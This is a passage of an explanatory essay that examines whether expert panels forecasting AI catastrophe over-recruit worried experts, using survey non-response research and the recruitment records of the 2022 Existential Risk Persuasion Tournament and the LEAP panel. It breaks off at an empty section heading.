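# Do expert panels on AI catastrophe recruit too many people who are already worried?

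## What would it mean for a risk panel to recruit too many worried experts?

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probability judgments from chosen experts. Risk analysts use it when there are too few past cases to calculate a frequency, as with volcanic eruptions or accidents at nuclear plants. For artificial intelligence (AI), an organiser generally defines an outcome and a date, invites a group of experts, asks each how likely the outcome is by that date, and summarises the answers as a single figure, usually the median, which has half the answers above it and half below. Some organisers also let the experts read one another's reasons and revise their answers.

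Surveys ask about different outcomes, and a probability for one outcome can't be used as a probability for another. A catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity or does harm on a similar scale. Extinction is the death of everyone, or nearly everyone. Disempowerment means that people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Many surveys ask instead about "existential catastrophe", which includes extinction and any other ruin from which humanity never recovers.

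Forecasts of AI catastrophe can't be checked within days, as rain forecasts can, so a panel's authority rests heavily on the choice of members. Experts disagree enormously about the risk. When Carlier, Clarke and Schuett surveyed people who work in AI safety and governance, individual estimates of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe ran from 0.1% to 100%, according to a summary in the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. They give no count for this, and language models drafted most of their text under human direction, but the range of estimates in the survey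 fits the claim. When opinions differ this much, changing a few members can move a panel's median a long way.

Here, a worried expert is one who gives AI catastrophe a substantial probability, and a sceptical expert is one who thinks the probability negligible or the question ill-posed. Critics usually complain that panels include too many worried experts. They often also suspect that organisers with ties to effective altruism (EA) recruit through the movement. EA is a philosophical and social movement about doing the most good, and parts of it fund and staff work on existential risk.

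### Four points at which selection acts

Selection can happen when people choose a field, when an organiser draws up a list, when those invited accept or decline, and when participants finish or drop out.

Experts choose their field years before any invitation, and organisers have no influence on that choice. But organisers do draw up the list of people from which they select invitees, which survey researchers call the sampling frame. The list can be broad and follow a fixed rule, such as including everyone who published at certain conferences in a given year, or it can consist of names that the organisers and their advisers happened to think of. People missing from the list have no effect on the result, and their absence does not lower the response rate.

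Uptake, or the response rate, is the share of invited people who take part, and an invited person who does not take part at all is a case of unit non-response. Non-response bias is the error that arises when participants' answers differ from those the non-participants would have given. According to the National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013), its size depends on how many people are missing and how far they differ from participants on the matter in question. Low uptake therefore does not prove that a panel is tilted. The Council cites a compilation of 59 studies, by Groves and Peytcheva, which found very little correlation between non-response rates and measured bias. It also describes two surveys, one with 25% uptake and one with 50%, whose results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 comparisons and differed by 4 to 8 percentage points on the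 other seven. Fairly high uptake does not rule out bias either. A Belgian health survey with 61.4% uptake gave an estimate of poor health 19% lower than the census, which had 96.5% uptake.

Participants may also skip questions or leave before the end, which is called item non-response. The National Research Council reports a rule of thumb from the American Association for Public Opinion Research that someone who answers less than half of the questions has broken off and counts as a refusal. Answering 50% to 80% makes a partial response, and 80% or more makes a complete one. The association has six formulas for the response rate, and some include partial responses, so two organisers can correctly report different rates for the same survey. Under the rule of thumb, a researcher who answers thirty questions about AI progress but skips the one about extinction counts as a complete respondent,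 even though the extinction figure doesn't include them.

Small differences in who is listed, who accepts and who finishes multiply. In an invented example, a field has 1,000 people, of whom 300 are worried and 700 are sceptical. An organiser lists 60 of the worried and 70 of the sceptics. Half of the worried and 30% of the sceptics accept, which leaves 30 and 21, and 27 and 17 of these finish. Worried experts were 30% of the field but are 61% of the panel, even though they never got through a stage at more than twice the sceptics' rate. Differences in opposite directions would offset each other.

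Organisers can detect some of these tilts more easily than others. If participants leave a panel midway, organisers can compare their early answers with those of the people who stayed. For people who decline an invitation, organisers have only what the invitation list records, such as a job title and perhaps a publication count. Comparing participants with invitees cannot reveal a tilt in the list itself, so organisers would have to compare the list with some wider population.

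### Too many compared with whom?

An organiser has to choose that wider population, called the reference population. It could be everyone who publishes AI research, the much smaller group who study AI safety, or the people policymakers consult, who might include company executives, professors and think-tank staff.

Whether a panel seems too worried depends on which group it is compared with. By Astral Codex Ten's account, a survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012–2014 found that people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at around 20%, while people in ordinary technical AI research put it at around 7%. In the later survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, the median among safety and governance staff was about 10% for an AI-related catastrophe. A panel whose typical member answers 10% would therefore seem worried next to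 the technical researchers, ordinary next to the safety staff, and rather relaxed next to the philosophers. These figures are second-hand and come from surveys done some years apart with different wording, so the gaps between them are rough, and the views of all three groups may have changed since. Even better figures would not settle which group the panel ought to resemble.

What counts as too many depends on the panel's purpose. If the panel is meant to report what the AI research community believes, it has too many worried experts when their share is larger than in that community. If it is meant to estimate the risk as accurately as possible, matching the community matters much less than the panelists' knowledge and judgment, and the dispute is about whose judgment is better. Safety researchers have spent the most time on the question. Their critics reply that studying a question without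 feedback need not make someone accurate, and that researchers who publish AI papers know the technology at least as well. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 included both experts and superforecasters, people with a record of very accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments.

An organiser who wants a debate may also recruit equal numbers from each camp. The panel's mix of views probably won't match that of any population. This does little harm if the organiser reports each camp separately, but it is misleading if someone pools the answers into one median and calls it the view of "experts".

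The third population, the people whom policymakers consult, is the hardest to use. No register lists them, and the group's membership changes with publicity, some of which comes from well-known panels. One could argue for an even wider population. Sarma and colleagues want econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology to join in forecasting about artificial general intelligence, because the field draws on a narrow set of disciplines. One can't infer from their job titles whether such people would worry more or less than AI researchers.

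Some sceptics fit none of these comparisons because they think the question has no meaningful answer. An expert who thinks the probability is one in a million can enter that number and lower the panel's figure, but these sceptics have no number to give, so they leave. Organisers can report how many sceptics left for this reason, but they would have to make up any probability they entered for them.

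### Why worried experts might be over-represented

The best-developed explanation concerns interest in the topic. *Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation* (Groves, Singer and Corning, 2000) starts from the observation that a feature of a survey request, such as its topic, payment or sponsor, sways some people more than others. A feature's leverage is how strongly it sways a given person for or against taking part, and its salience is how prominent the request makes it. In the paper's example, payment raised cooperation less among people whose community involvement probably already gave them a reason to help.

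On this theory, serious error arises when people differ both in how much a feature sways them and in what the survey measures. A survey on AI catastrophe is close to the worst case, because worry is both what it measures and a plausible motive for replying. A survey of the same researchers about their preferred programming language would run much less risk, even with the same response rate.

Groves, Presser and Dipko (2004), in *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions*, tested experimentally whether people interested in a survey's topic are more likely to take part. They sampled five populations with known links to particular topics, and varied the survey among five topics and two incentive levels. They hypothesized that interested people cooperate more, that money narrows the difference, and that the difference distorts key statistics. Gummer, Bartholomäus and Weiß (2026)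 note in *Respondents’ Preferred Survey Topics* that the experiment found people were more likely to take part if the topic interested them. The direction of that effect may well carry over to AI researchers, but its size may not, since busy academics weigh requests differently from members of the public. Only data on participation by AI experts can show how large the effect is for them.

Other evidence fits, though some of it is weak. Keusch's *The role of topic interest and topic salience in online panel web surveys* cites a German study in which 92% of 2,000 respondents called an interesting topic an important or very important reason to take part. These were self-reports from people who had already agreed to answer a survey. Keusch also cites work by Tuten, who found that interest in the topic named in an email's subject line strongly influences whether the recipient opens the email.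 According to a Scottish Government review, people join more readily if they believe their answers can make a difference, and someone who expects AI to cause a disaster has an obvious reason to believe this.

The nearest parallel to the AI case may be volunteering. Volunteers answer surveys at higher rates than other people, so surveys overstate how common volunteering is. The usual remedy is reweighting (also called raking), which means adjusting participants' weights until the panel matches the sampling frame on chosen traits. This works when the chosen traits include the one causing the imbalance. In a 2005 American survey on adult education, women answered more often than men, and weighting by sex solved the problem. The National Research Council reports that reweighting doesn't solve the problem for volunteering, because volunteers respond more often within each demographic group. An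 organiser of an AI panel can weight by country, seniority, citations or employer. But two professors who match on all four can hold opposite views of extinction, and if only the worried one replies, weighting on those traits can't correct for the other's absence.

Organisers can try to limit this selection by paying participants. *Science and survey management*, an article on survey design, notes that larger incentives may help to recruit people with no interest in the topic. Organisers can also describe the survey in neutral terms. Gummer and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by McGregor and co-authors in which an invitation that left out the survey's political content drew a higher response rate than one that mentioned it. For AI, that would mean inviting people to a survey on "the future of AI" without mentioning extinction. But participants would still reach the extinction question,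 and those it annoys can skip it or quit, so part of the selection may move from acceptance to completion. Interest probably affects completion too. *Dropouts on the Web* describes how general interest in the topic helps to carry people through the opening of an online survey before fatigue and boredom matter more, and Gummer and colleagues cite a study of political panels in which politically interested people were less likely to drop out.

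Panels can also lean towards worried experts because of whom the organisers know. People who build panels on existential risk tend to care about existential risk, and the experts they think of will often be people they have met at workshops, funded or worked beside, so they can skew a panel without intending to. Referrals extend the effect. If an organiser starts with ten safety researchers and asks each for five names, the fifty names will come mostly from the circles in which those ten move, and so will the names from a second round. Sceptics who have never attended a safety workshop may be many referrals away from anyone on the starting list. Survey statisticians use a formal version of this method, respondent-driven sampling, which records who recruited whom so that they can correct for the bias, but an organiser who only asks colleagues for suggestions has no such record.

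Finally, experts who dismiss the risk may refuse to take part. Astral Codex Ten raised this possibility about the early surveys of AI researchers, suggesting that the least speculative-minded might think the whole issue stupid and never return the form. The National Research Council lists the topic and negative attitudes toward the sponsor among the main reasons people refuse telephone surveys. A sceptic who regards talk of extinction as a distraction promoted by EA money has both reasons to refuse, and may also fear that any answer, even "0.01%", would make the exercise look respectable.

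### Causes that push the other way

Worried experts are not always the easiest to recruit. According to *Toward a Benefit-Cost Theory of Survey Participation*, people take part when they judge that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and for some worried experts the drawbacks are large. A safety researcher who believes that only a few years are left to solve the problem may see a long forecasting exercise as a poor use of a month. There are also few safety specialists, so the same people probably receive repeated requests. How often people are interviewed is one of four elements in a standard definition of respondent burden cited by the National Research Council.

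Employers' rules may also discourage experts from taking part. Many people who work on the most advanced systems are employed by companies with rules on confidentiality and public statements. They may decline out of caution even if the organiser promises anonymity, especially in a specialism where a job description can identify a person. The Council's list of reasons for refusal includes confidentiality, timing and expected burden, but it comes from telephone surveys of the general public, so applying it to worried staff at AI companies is an inference. The company rules would also keep their unworried colleagues away.

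Sceptics can be as interested in the topic as worried experts. In leverage-salience theory, what counts is how strongly the topic sways a person's decision to take part, and a researcher who finds predictions of doom absurd may be keen to say so, especially if they dislike what earlier surveys reported. If both camps respond eagerly, the panel will include too few indifferent researchers and be more polarised than the field, without necessarily having a higher median.

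### Why career choice is a separate problem

Even if every AI safety researcher in the world were invited and completed the survey, leaving no non-response bias, the panel could still be tilted towards worry, since people may have entered the field because they were already worried. Astral Codex Ten makes this point about the survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, saying that it covered people who were already concerned that AI might be dangerous and had dedicated their careers to addressing it. An outsider learns little from such people reporting concern. A poll of clergy on the existence of God would have a similar weakness, even if all of them responded.

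The same pattern has another explanation. People may study the arguments and become worried because the arguments are good, in which case their worry is the kind of evidence one hopes to get from experts. Researchers cannot distinguish the two explanations with a single survey, since both predict a worried field. It would help to know what people believed before they entered the field, how their estimates changed as they spent time on the subject, and what those who left now think. Even that would not settle the matter, because people who find the arguments weak may never enter the field, or may leave before anyone lists them as experts.

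Using AI authors as the reference population does not solve the problem. Most of them entered the field because they found the technology exciting or useful, and many earn a living from its progress. Someone who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone has a reason not to spend a career building it, so some of the most worried potential authors may never have joined the field.

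## Who was recruited for the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and how?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced some of the most quoted estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier research identified the superforecasters, organised it with the economist Ezra Karger. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger says that he and Tetlock applied for a grant in the summer of 2021, after finding that nobody had systematically asked a large group about long-term risks to humanity. The philosopher Toby Ord had published a table of estimates in his book *The Precipice*, but they were only his own.

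The tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) from the Forecasting Research Institute, which Karger and Tetlock run with Josh Rosenberg. Participants debated 59 questions about AI, nuclear war, biological risks and climate change. Matt Clancy writes in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) that participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Each superforecaster team later merged with an expert team for a second round of debate. Karger says that in the last stage the teams looked at one another's forecasts and could revise their own. Clancy reports that people typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

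The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Some summaries swap the two numbers, but the organisers' breakdown of the experts by field adds up to 80: 32 on AI, 15 "general" experts who study long-run risks to humanity, 12 on biological risk, 12 on nuclear risk and 9 on climate.

### How people came to apply

The organisers had no list of experts to sample from. According to their full report, they contacted organisations working on existential risk, relevant university departments, and research labs at universities and companies. They also advertised through blogs and Twitter. Karger adds that they asked their professional contacts to forward the invitation to experts they knew. About 500 people applied. Nobody knows how many others saw an invitation and ignored it, so it is impossible to calculate a response rate or make the usual comparison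 between participants and invitees.

Two of the recruiting documents are still online, and both use the project's original name. The organisers used an early form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, to collect email addresses from people who might take part. They promised a longer survey within a couple of weeks, when "broader recruiting efforts" would begin. A fuller call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The organisers wanted people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could give at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. They encouraged anyone unsure of qualifying to apply anyway, and asked readers to share the call.

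That call probably attracted worried people more than sceptical ones. An AI researcher who thinks extinction is a silly topic is unlikely to have studied it, even informally, so the first requirement would put off many of the sceptics a balanced panel needs. The post also carried endorsements, including one from the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of EA, who called participation "a very high-impact activity". Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, which has close ties to the movement, told experts deciding whether to contribute that his foundation had not funded the tournament but that he found it exciting. Both names carry weight with people in EA but would mean little to most machine-learning professors, and might put off those who distrust the movement. But the post was only one of several channels, and an invitation that reached a university department may have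 attracted quite different people.

The organisers also offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. At the minimum commitment of 36 to 48 hours, the lowest payment comes to roughly $42 to $56 an hour. That is decent pay for a graduate student but unlikely to tempt a senior engineer at an AI company, so the payment may have attracted more junior people than busy ones. Karger says the experts may have been younger on average than the people one generally thinks of as experts.

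Applicants had to answer some initial questions about their own views on existential risk. Ten of those who completed the form won $2,000 each, with better odds for accurate answers to certain forecasting questions. Survey researchers rarely have the opinions of people who did not end up on their panel, but the organisers could use these answers to compare the applicants they accepted with those they turned down. They had no such answers from people who never applied.

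### How the organisers chose among the applicants

Two analysts independently sorted the applicants, using their publication records and work history. When they disagreed, a third person decided after a group discussion. The organisers offered places to the applicants with the most expertise, and Karger says they also aimed to recruit experts on each topic roughly in proportion to its number of questions. AI had the most questions, so it got the most experts.

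This procedure doesn't select for worry directly, but it could do so indirectly, depending on what the analysts accepted as relevant work. People who have written several papers about catastrophic risk from AI have an obvious claim to expertise on the topic, and they tend to take the risk seriously. A researcher who has spent ten years improving image recognition has published more on AI itself but perhaps nothing on catastrophe. The organisers recruited both kinds of people. Their report mentions well-published AI researchers from leading industrial and academic labs, graduate students with backgrounds in synthetic biology, and generalists at think tanks.

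The superforecasters were recruited differently. They had earned the title over a year or two of forecasting things like foreign elections and the price of gold, so the organisers could draw on people they already knew. At least one participant thought the screening was loose here too, writing afterwards that, as far as he understood, the organisers had counted him as a superforecaster although he wasn't one. Another, who had seen some baffling answers, suspected the selection hadn't been very strict. These are impressions from a few people who each saw a small part of the tournament.

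### The share with EA ties

The organisers acknowledge in their report that the sample "drew heavily from the Effective Altruism (EA) community". About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended an EA meetup, which is roughly 34 experts and 8 superforecasters if everyone answered the question.

Meetup attendance is a rough measure of ties to effective altruism. It includes a sceptic who went once out of curiosity, and it misses a researcher who has never been to a meetup but is paid by an EA foundation. So the share with some connection could be higher than 42%, and the share who are strongly committed is probably lower. The figure also covers experts in every field, so the share among the 32 AI experts may be quite different.

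Among the experts, 44% told the organisers they had worked more than 200 hours (about five full working weeks) directly on causes related to existential risk in the previous year, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

Whether 42% is too high depends on the comparison group. The share of people who have been to an EA meetup is almost certainly far smaller among everyone who publishes AI research, but 42% might be unremarkable among people who work full-time on AI safety. Karger calls the experts "in many ways a convenience sample" (people who were easy to reach and willing to take part) and doesn't claim that they represent either group. He asks readers to keep in mind that the experts were people who wanted to spend four months forecasting.

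### What the two groups forecast

In the tournament, a catastrophe was an event that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years, and extinction was a fall in the population to below 5,000. Karger gives the following medians for 2100.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% (AI experts) | 2% |
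| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% (nuclear experts) | 0.07% |
| Extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.004% | almost the same |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% (all experts) | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% (all experts) | 9% |

The AI experts' published median for extinction from AI is 3%, but other figures are in circulation. *The Economist* reported a median of 3.9% in an article that appeared before the organisers released their results. Later in the same interview, Karger recalls the AI figures as 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, but those are the medians for extinction from any cause, and 6% is twice the AI experts' estimate for AI.

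Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the version of the study published in a forecasting journal, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. So the initial choice of panelists more or less determines the result. A tilt in recruitment would have mattered less if debate had brought everyone to a common figure.

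The organisers present forecasts separately for domain experts, who specialise in the risk in question, and for experts in other fields. The gap between domain experts and superforecasters is not peculiar to AI. On extinction, the AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', and the nuclear experts' median was about seven times as high. The similarity suggests that specialists in a danger tend to rate it highly, whatever the reason. The groups agreed on risks with a long record, such as asteroids. Karger takes this as a sign that the experts weren't simply bad at handling small probabilities. I think it also counts a little against the idea that recruitment brought in people who exaggerate every danger, though the geological record leaves even pessimists little room to exaggerate these risks.

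Comparing fields can't isolate the effect of EA, because people who had attended EA meetups could be in any of them. Comparing experts with superforecasters can't either, because the two groups differ greatly in EA attendance but also in subject knowledge, forecasting record and time spent on existential risk, any of which could produce the gap. A more direct test would compare AI experts who had attended a meetup with those who hadn't. If the 42% attendance rate held among the 32 AI experts, though, the groups would have about 13 and 19 people, and swapping one or two people can shift the median of such a small group a lot.

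Participants also had to predict what other groups would answer, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that those who did this best gave lower estimates of the risks. For AI extinction by 2100, the best fifth of the superforecasters had a median of 0.088%, against 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. This does not necessarily mean that more perceptive participants were less worried, because people often assume that others think as they do, so somebody with a low estimate will find it easier to guess the low answers of superforecasters. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute later reported no correlation between beliefs about existential risk and accuracy on the short-run questions whose answers had become known.

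Question format, as well as recruitment, can affect such estimates. When the organisers asked members of the public about extinction, the median answer was 5% in one format and about 1 in 15 million in another, which used odds and gave examples of rare events. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among experts, because most already had considered views, and among superforecasters, because they are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but a much smaller effect could still be as large as the eightfold gap between the two groups.

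### Complaints about who counted as an expert

AI Impacts, a research group that itself surveys AI researchers, left the tournament off its list of expert surveys while it waited for the full report. In *AI Risk Surveys* (2023), the group said it was "tentatively concerned about population quality and sampling bias". Its one example was that the organisers had invited Zach Stein-Perlman to take part as an AI expert in May 2022, although he was not one.

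One mistaken invitation doesn't show how common such mistakes were, and all 80 experts in the final sample had passed the analysts' screening. But only 32 people in the tournament counted as AI experts, so three or four misplaced people would make up around a tenth of that group.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more concerned about AI than most of the others, raised a related doubt, as quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he met, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. It seemed to him that the organisers had chosen experts for having some respectable publication related to a catastrophic risk. He says he interacted with only a small fraction of the 169 participants, so there may have been well-published AI researchers on other teams. But if he is right about the typical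 expert, the group contained more people who write about AI risk than build AI systems.

These complaints are about competence, and it is less clear what they imply about how worried the experts were. If unqualified people got in through EA networks, they probably pushed the median estimate of AI risk up. But Scott Alexander suggests on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that some of the "AI experts" might have been people who make robot arms and had never encountered the arguments about extinction, which could have pushed the median down. Alexander puts the risk of extinction from AI far higher than the tournament's forecasts did, so he has his own reason to suspect that its experts were ill-informed.

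Karger concedes much of the general criticism. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, he calls the recruitment of experts "somewhat ad hoc" and the question of who the experts were a very good criticism. He acknowledges that the sample included people associated with EA. If he ran the tournament again, he would like to start with something like 2,000 people selected in a specific way, sample from them, and explain how the participants relate to the larger group. He cites the surveys that Katja Grace runs at AI Impacts as an example of starting from a defined list. He adds that such surveys also have trouble with people who drop out or make little effort. That is true, but their organisers can at least identify the group that the missing people belonged to.

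### Who stayed to the end

About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 39 experts remained. If the AI experts dropped out at the same rate, about 16 of the 32 finished the tournament.

Karger regards this attrition as a big problem for measuring how far people changed their minds, but he isn't too worried about the overall forecasts. He argues that those who stayed hardly changed their estimates, and that those who left probably wouldn't have changed theirs much either. But those who left may have started with different estimates from those who stayed. If the experts who quit had a median of 1% for AI extinction and those who stayed had a median of 5%, the final median would be too high for the original sample even if nobody changed their estimate. The organisers could check this against the first-stage forecasts of those who quit.

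Superforecasters already consider forecasting worth their free time, but a four-month tournament with teams, prizes and written arguments about human extinction is a much odder commitment for a university researcher. The experts who joined and stayed may have had a taste for unconventional projects, and such people may also be readier to believe unconventional claims about AI. One reader of the results proposed this explanation. As far as I can see it is only a guess, although a personality questionnaire could test it. Other participants gave more ordinary reasons for losing interest, including the effort involved and the lack of any requirement to post once the experts and superforecasters had merged.

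The institute changed its methods because of the dropouts. For a later study of nuclear risk, Karger and his colleagues decided to give about 100 experts one survey, or perhaps two, without months of online discussion. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel also relies on repeated surveys. A shorter task should attract busier people and lose fewer of them, but they would put less thought into each answer.

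### The 2024 adversarial collaboration

Some critics had complained that the tournament's experts were poor advocates for the worried side, and that participants had covered too many subjects to argue properly about AI. The institute responded with a smaller project led by Rosenberg and published the results in 2024. The project was an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It had 22 participants, 11 sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it.

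The organisers recruited the sceptics from tournament participants who had given very low forecasts of AI extinction. Nine were superforecasters, who are skilled generalists, and two were domain experts. Few if any were prominent AI researchers who publicly dismiss the risk. To find the concerned participants, the organisers asked staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the EA community who spend a lot of time thinking about AI risk to recommend people who could argue the case thoughtfully.

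At the start, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. Existential catastrophe is a broader outcome than extinction, so neither figure is directly comparable with the tournament's extinction forecasts of 0.38% and 3%.

The gap is 250-fold because the organisers recruited people from both sides of it. If only 11 of a field's 1,000 researchers were worried, an organiser who wanted 11 from each camp would invite all the worried ones and 11 of the other 989. If 989 were worried and 11 were sceptics, the organiser would still end up with 11 of each, and could get exactly the same two medians. The medians therefore don't show how common either view is. Pooling the 22 answers would be worse. If every sceptic gave a lower number than every concerned participant, the pooled median would be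 halfway between the highest sceptical answer and the lowest concerned one, so it would depend on just two people.

Participants worked together for about eight weeks, reading background material, debating online and joining video calls with outside experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant about 30. People who work on AI risk full-time may have had less time to spare or felt they already knew the arguments.

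The two camps' estimates converged little. The organisers asked each side how its estimate would change if certain events did or did not happen by 2030. They expected the most informative of these questions to close only about one percentage point of the gap. But the two camps gave similar answers to other questions. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI systems would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. They were also asked about a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years, including extinction and the loss of half the population along with a large drop in wellbeing. The sceptics put the chance of these outcomes at 30%, and the concerned group at 40%. Sorting experts by their answer to that question would have put most of these sceptics among the worried.

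## Do experts with effective-altruist ties accept invitations more often?

The organisers of the 2022 tournament did not know how many experts had seen their invitation and ignored it. For the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, they listed experts before inviting them and worked out how many had ties to EA. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 14% of invitees had such ties, compared with 28% of respondents.

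LEAP requires much less work from its members than the tournament did. Each survey has five or six forecasting questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on it. The institute pays experts $2,000 for a year of twelve surveys, or about $227 an hour at the median pace, several times the lowest rate in the tournament. Short surveys and good pay ought to attract people with no particular interest in existential risk. Open Philanthropy and a private donor, Craig Falls, funded the work, so some invitees would have recognised an EA funder.

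### How the institute built its lists

The institute wants the panel to represent the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI. It defined four communities of these experts and set rules for finding members of each.

For computer science, the institute took the 200 most-cited authors in AI, the 100 most-cited early- or mid-career authors, and lead authors of the best-reviewed papers at two leading conferences. For economics, it took highly cited authors on AI, technology and growth, and members of a standing panel of prominent American economists. The industry list consisted of contributors to leading language models and technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million. For policy, the institute picked five researchers at random from each of 62 think tanks, or AI programmes within think tanks. It also added people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the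 most influential people in AI.

Most of these rules have nothing to do with opinions about catastrophe. The policy rule comes closest, because some think tanks exist largely to work on AI risk. The best-represented organisations among the policy respondents include two of that kind, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Future of Life Institute, and three others, Brookings, AI Now and Data & Society.

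Too few people answered at first, so the institute enlarged its lists. Murphy and colleagues give the counts below. The last column divides the number of participants by the number of people on the full list, assuming everyone on it received an invitation.

| Community | First list | Full list | Completed at least one survey | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
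| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Total | 1,773 | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

The panel has 339 experts, 59 more than the table accounts for. The extra people probably include many recommended by other experts, since the institute recruited by referral as well as from its lists. Either way, only about 7% or 8% of those invited accepted, so participants could differ a lot from those who didn't take part.

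### What counts as a tie to EA

The institute counted experts as EA-affiliated if they or their employers had ever received funding from EA sources, or if they had publicly endorsed EA or called themselves affiliated with it or adjacent to it. It also counted anyone whose work focused on EA, AI safety, global catastrophic risks or existential risks, whatever they thought of the movement.

Murphy and colleagues call these criteria permissive and say they wanted an upper bound. A sceptic who works at an institute with an EA grant counts as affiliated, as does a safety researcher who dislikes EA, and so would every employee of the Forecasting Research Institute. The organisers must have used some judgment in applying the employer rule, because EA foundations have given money to large universities, and a literal reading would have counted many professors with no connection to the grants.

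In the tournament, 42% of experts had attended an EA meetup. LEAP used a much broader definition of EA ties, and only 28% of its members met it. So LEAP almost certainly has a smaller share of members with EA ties than the tournament had, even though the same institute ran both.

A loose definition of effective-altruist ties probably makes the difference in acceptance look smaller than it is for committed members of the movement. Someone whose only tie is an old grant to their employer has no special reason to accept, so they probably accept about as often as other invitees. If the group with ties includes both such people and others who care a great deal about AI risk, the committed ones must accept more often than the group's average.

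### From shares to acceptance rates

One can turn the two percentages into a ratio of acceptance rates. Suppose the institute invites 1,000 people, of whom 140 have EA ties and 860 don't. If a fraction *a* of those with ties and a fraction *b* of those without accept, the panel has 140*a* members with ties and 860*b* without. The institute found 28 members with ties for every 72 without, so

140*a* / 860*b* = 28/72

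and therefore

*a*/*b* = (0.28/0.14) / (0.72/0.86) ≈ 2.4.

On this reading, experts with EA ties were about 2.4 times as likely to accept. With an overall acceptance rate of 7%, that would mean roughly 14% of them accepted, compared with 6% of the others. The large majority of both groups said no or didn't reply.

Chance can't explain much of this difference. With about 300 respondents, random variation would move the 28% by some five points in either direction, which gives a ratio between about 1.8 and 3. But the calculation also assumes that the 14% describes everyone invited, when it covers only the first lists. The respondents include people the institute invited later and people whom other experts recommended.

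### Could the later invitations explain the gap?

More than half of the people on the full list (2,240 of 4,013) were added later. If they had EA ties more often than the people on the first lists, some of the rise from 14% to 28% would be due to whom the institute invited rather than who accepted.

The ratio is quite sensitive to the share of all invitees with EA ties. It would be about 1.6 if that share were 20%, and 3.5 if it were 10%. For acceptance rates to be equal, the share would have to be 28%, which would require about 876 of the 2,240 later additions to have ties. That is hard to believe, because only 514 of the additions were policy people. Even if all of them had EA ties, another 362 of the economists, computer scientists and company staff would need to have them too.

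The later policy invitations may even have lowered the share of invitees with EA ties. The institute sent extra invitations to think tanks with low response rates, inviting up to 20 more people at each one where at most a tenth had replied. If organisations close to EA had replied well, these invitations went mostly to the others. Almost half of all the added invitees were industry staff, who seem no more likely than think-tank researchers to have EA ties. So the share among all invitees could well be below 14%, which would put the true ratio above 2.4.

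Referrals are a more serious problem. Invited experts could recommend others, which added 172 invitees. The institute asked each expert to name two people they expected to largely agree with and two they expected to largely disagree with, and allowed further names. This is a sensible precaution against experts recruiting their friends, and it improves on the tournament, whose organisers asked contacts to pass the invitation on. It can't guarantee balance, though, because experts may find it easier to think of people they agree with, and colleagues who share the recommender's interests may be more likely to accept. The institute's quality filter, which required citations or a match with another recruitment rule, excluded only seven of the recommended people who enrolled.

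Suppose all 59 people missing from the table came by referral and half of them had EA ties. If 28% of the whole panel had ties, then about 23% of the 280 people from the lists did, and the ratio of acceptance rates falls from 2.4 to about 1.9. The difference would disappear only if about 56 of the 59 had EA ties, so referrals could explain part of the gap but are unlikely to explain all of it.

The institute also invited research staff from Epoch AI, a group that collects data on AI trends, but left them out when it calculated the targets. That would add a few more respondents who weren't counted in the 14%.

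### Other reasons for the difference

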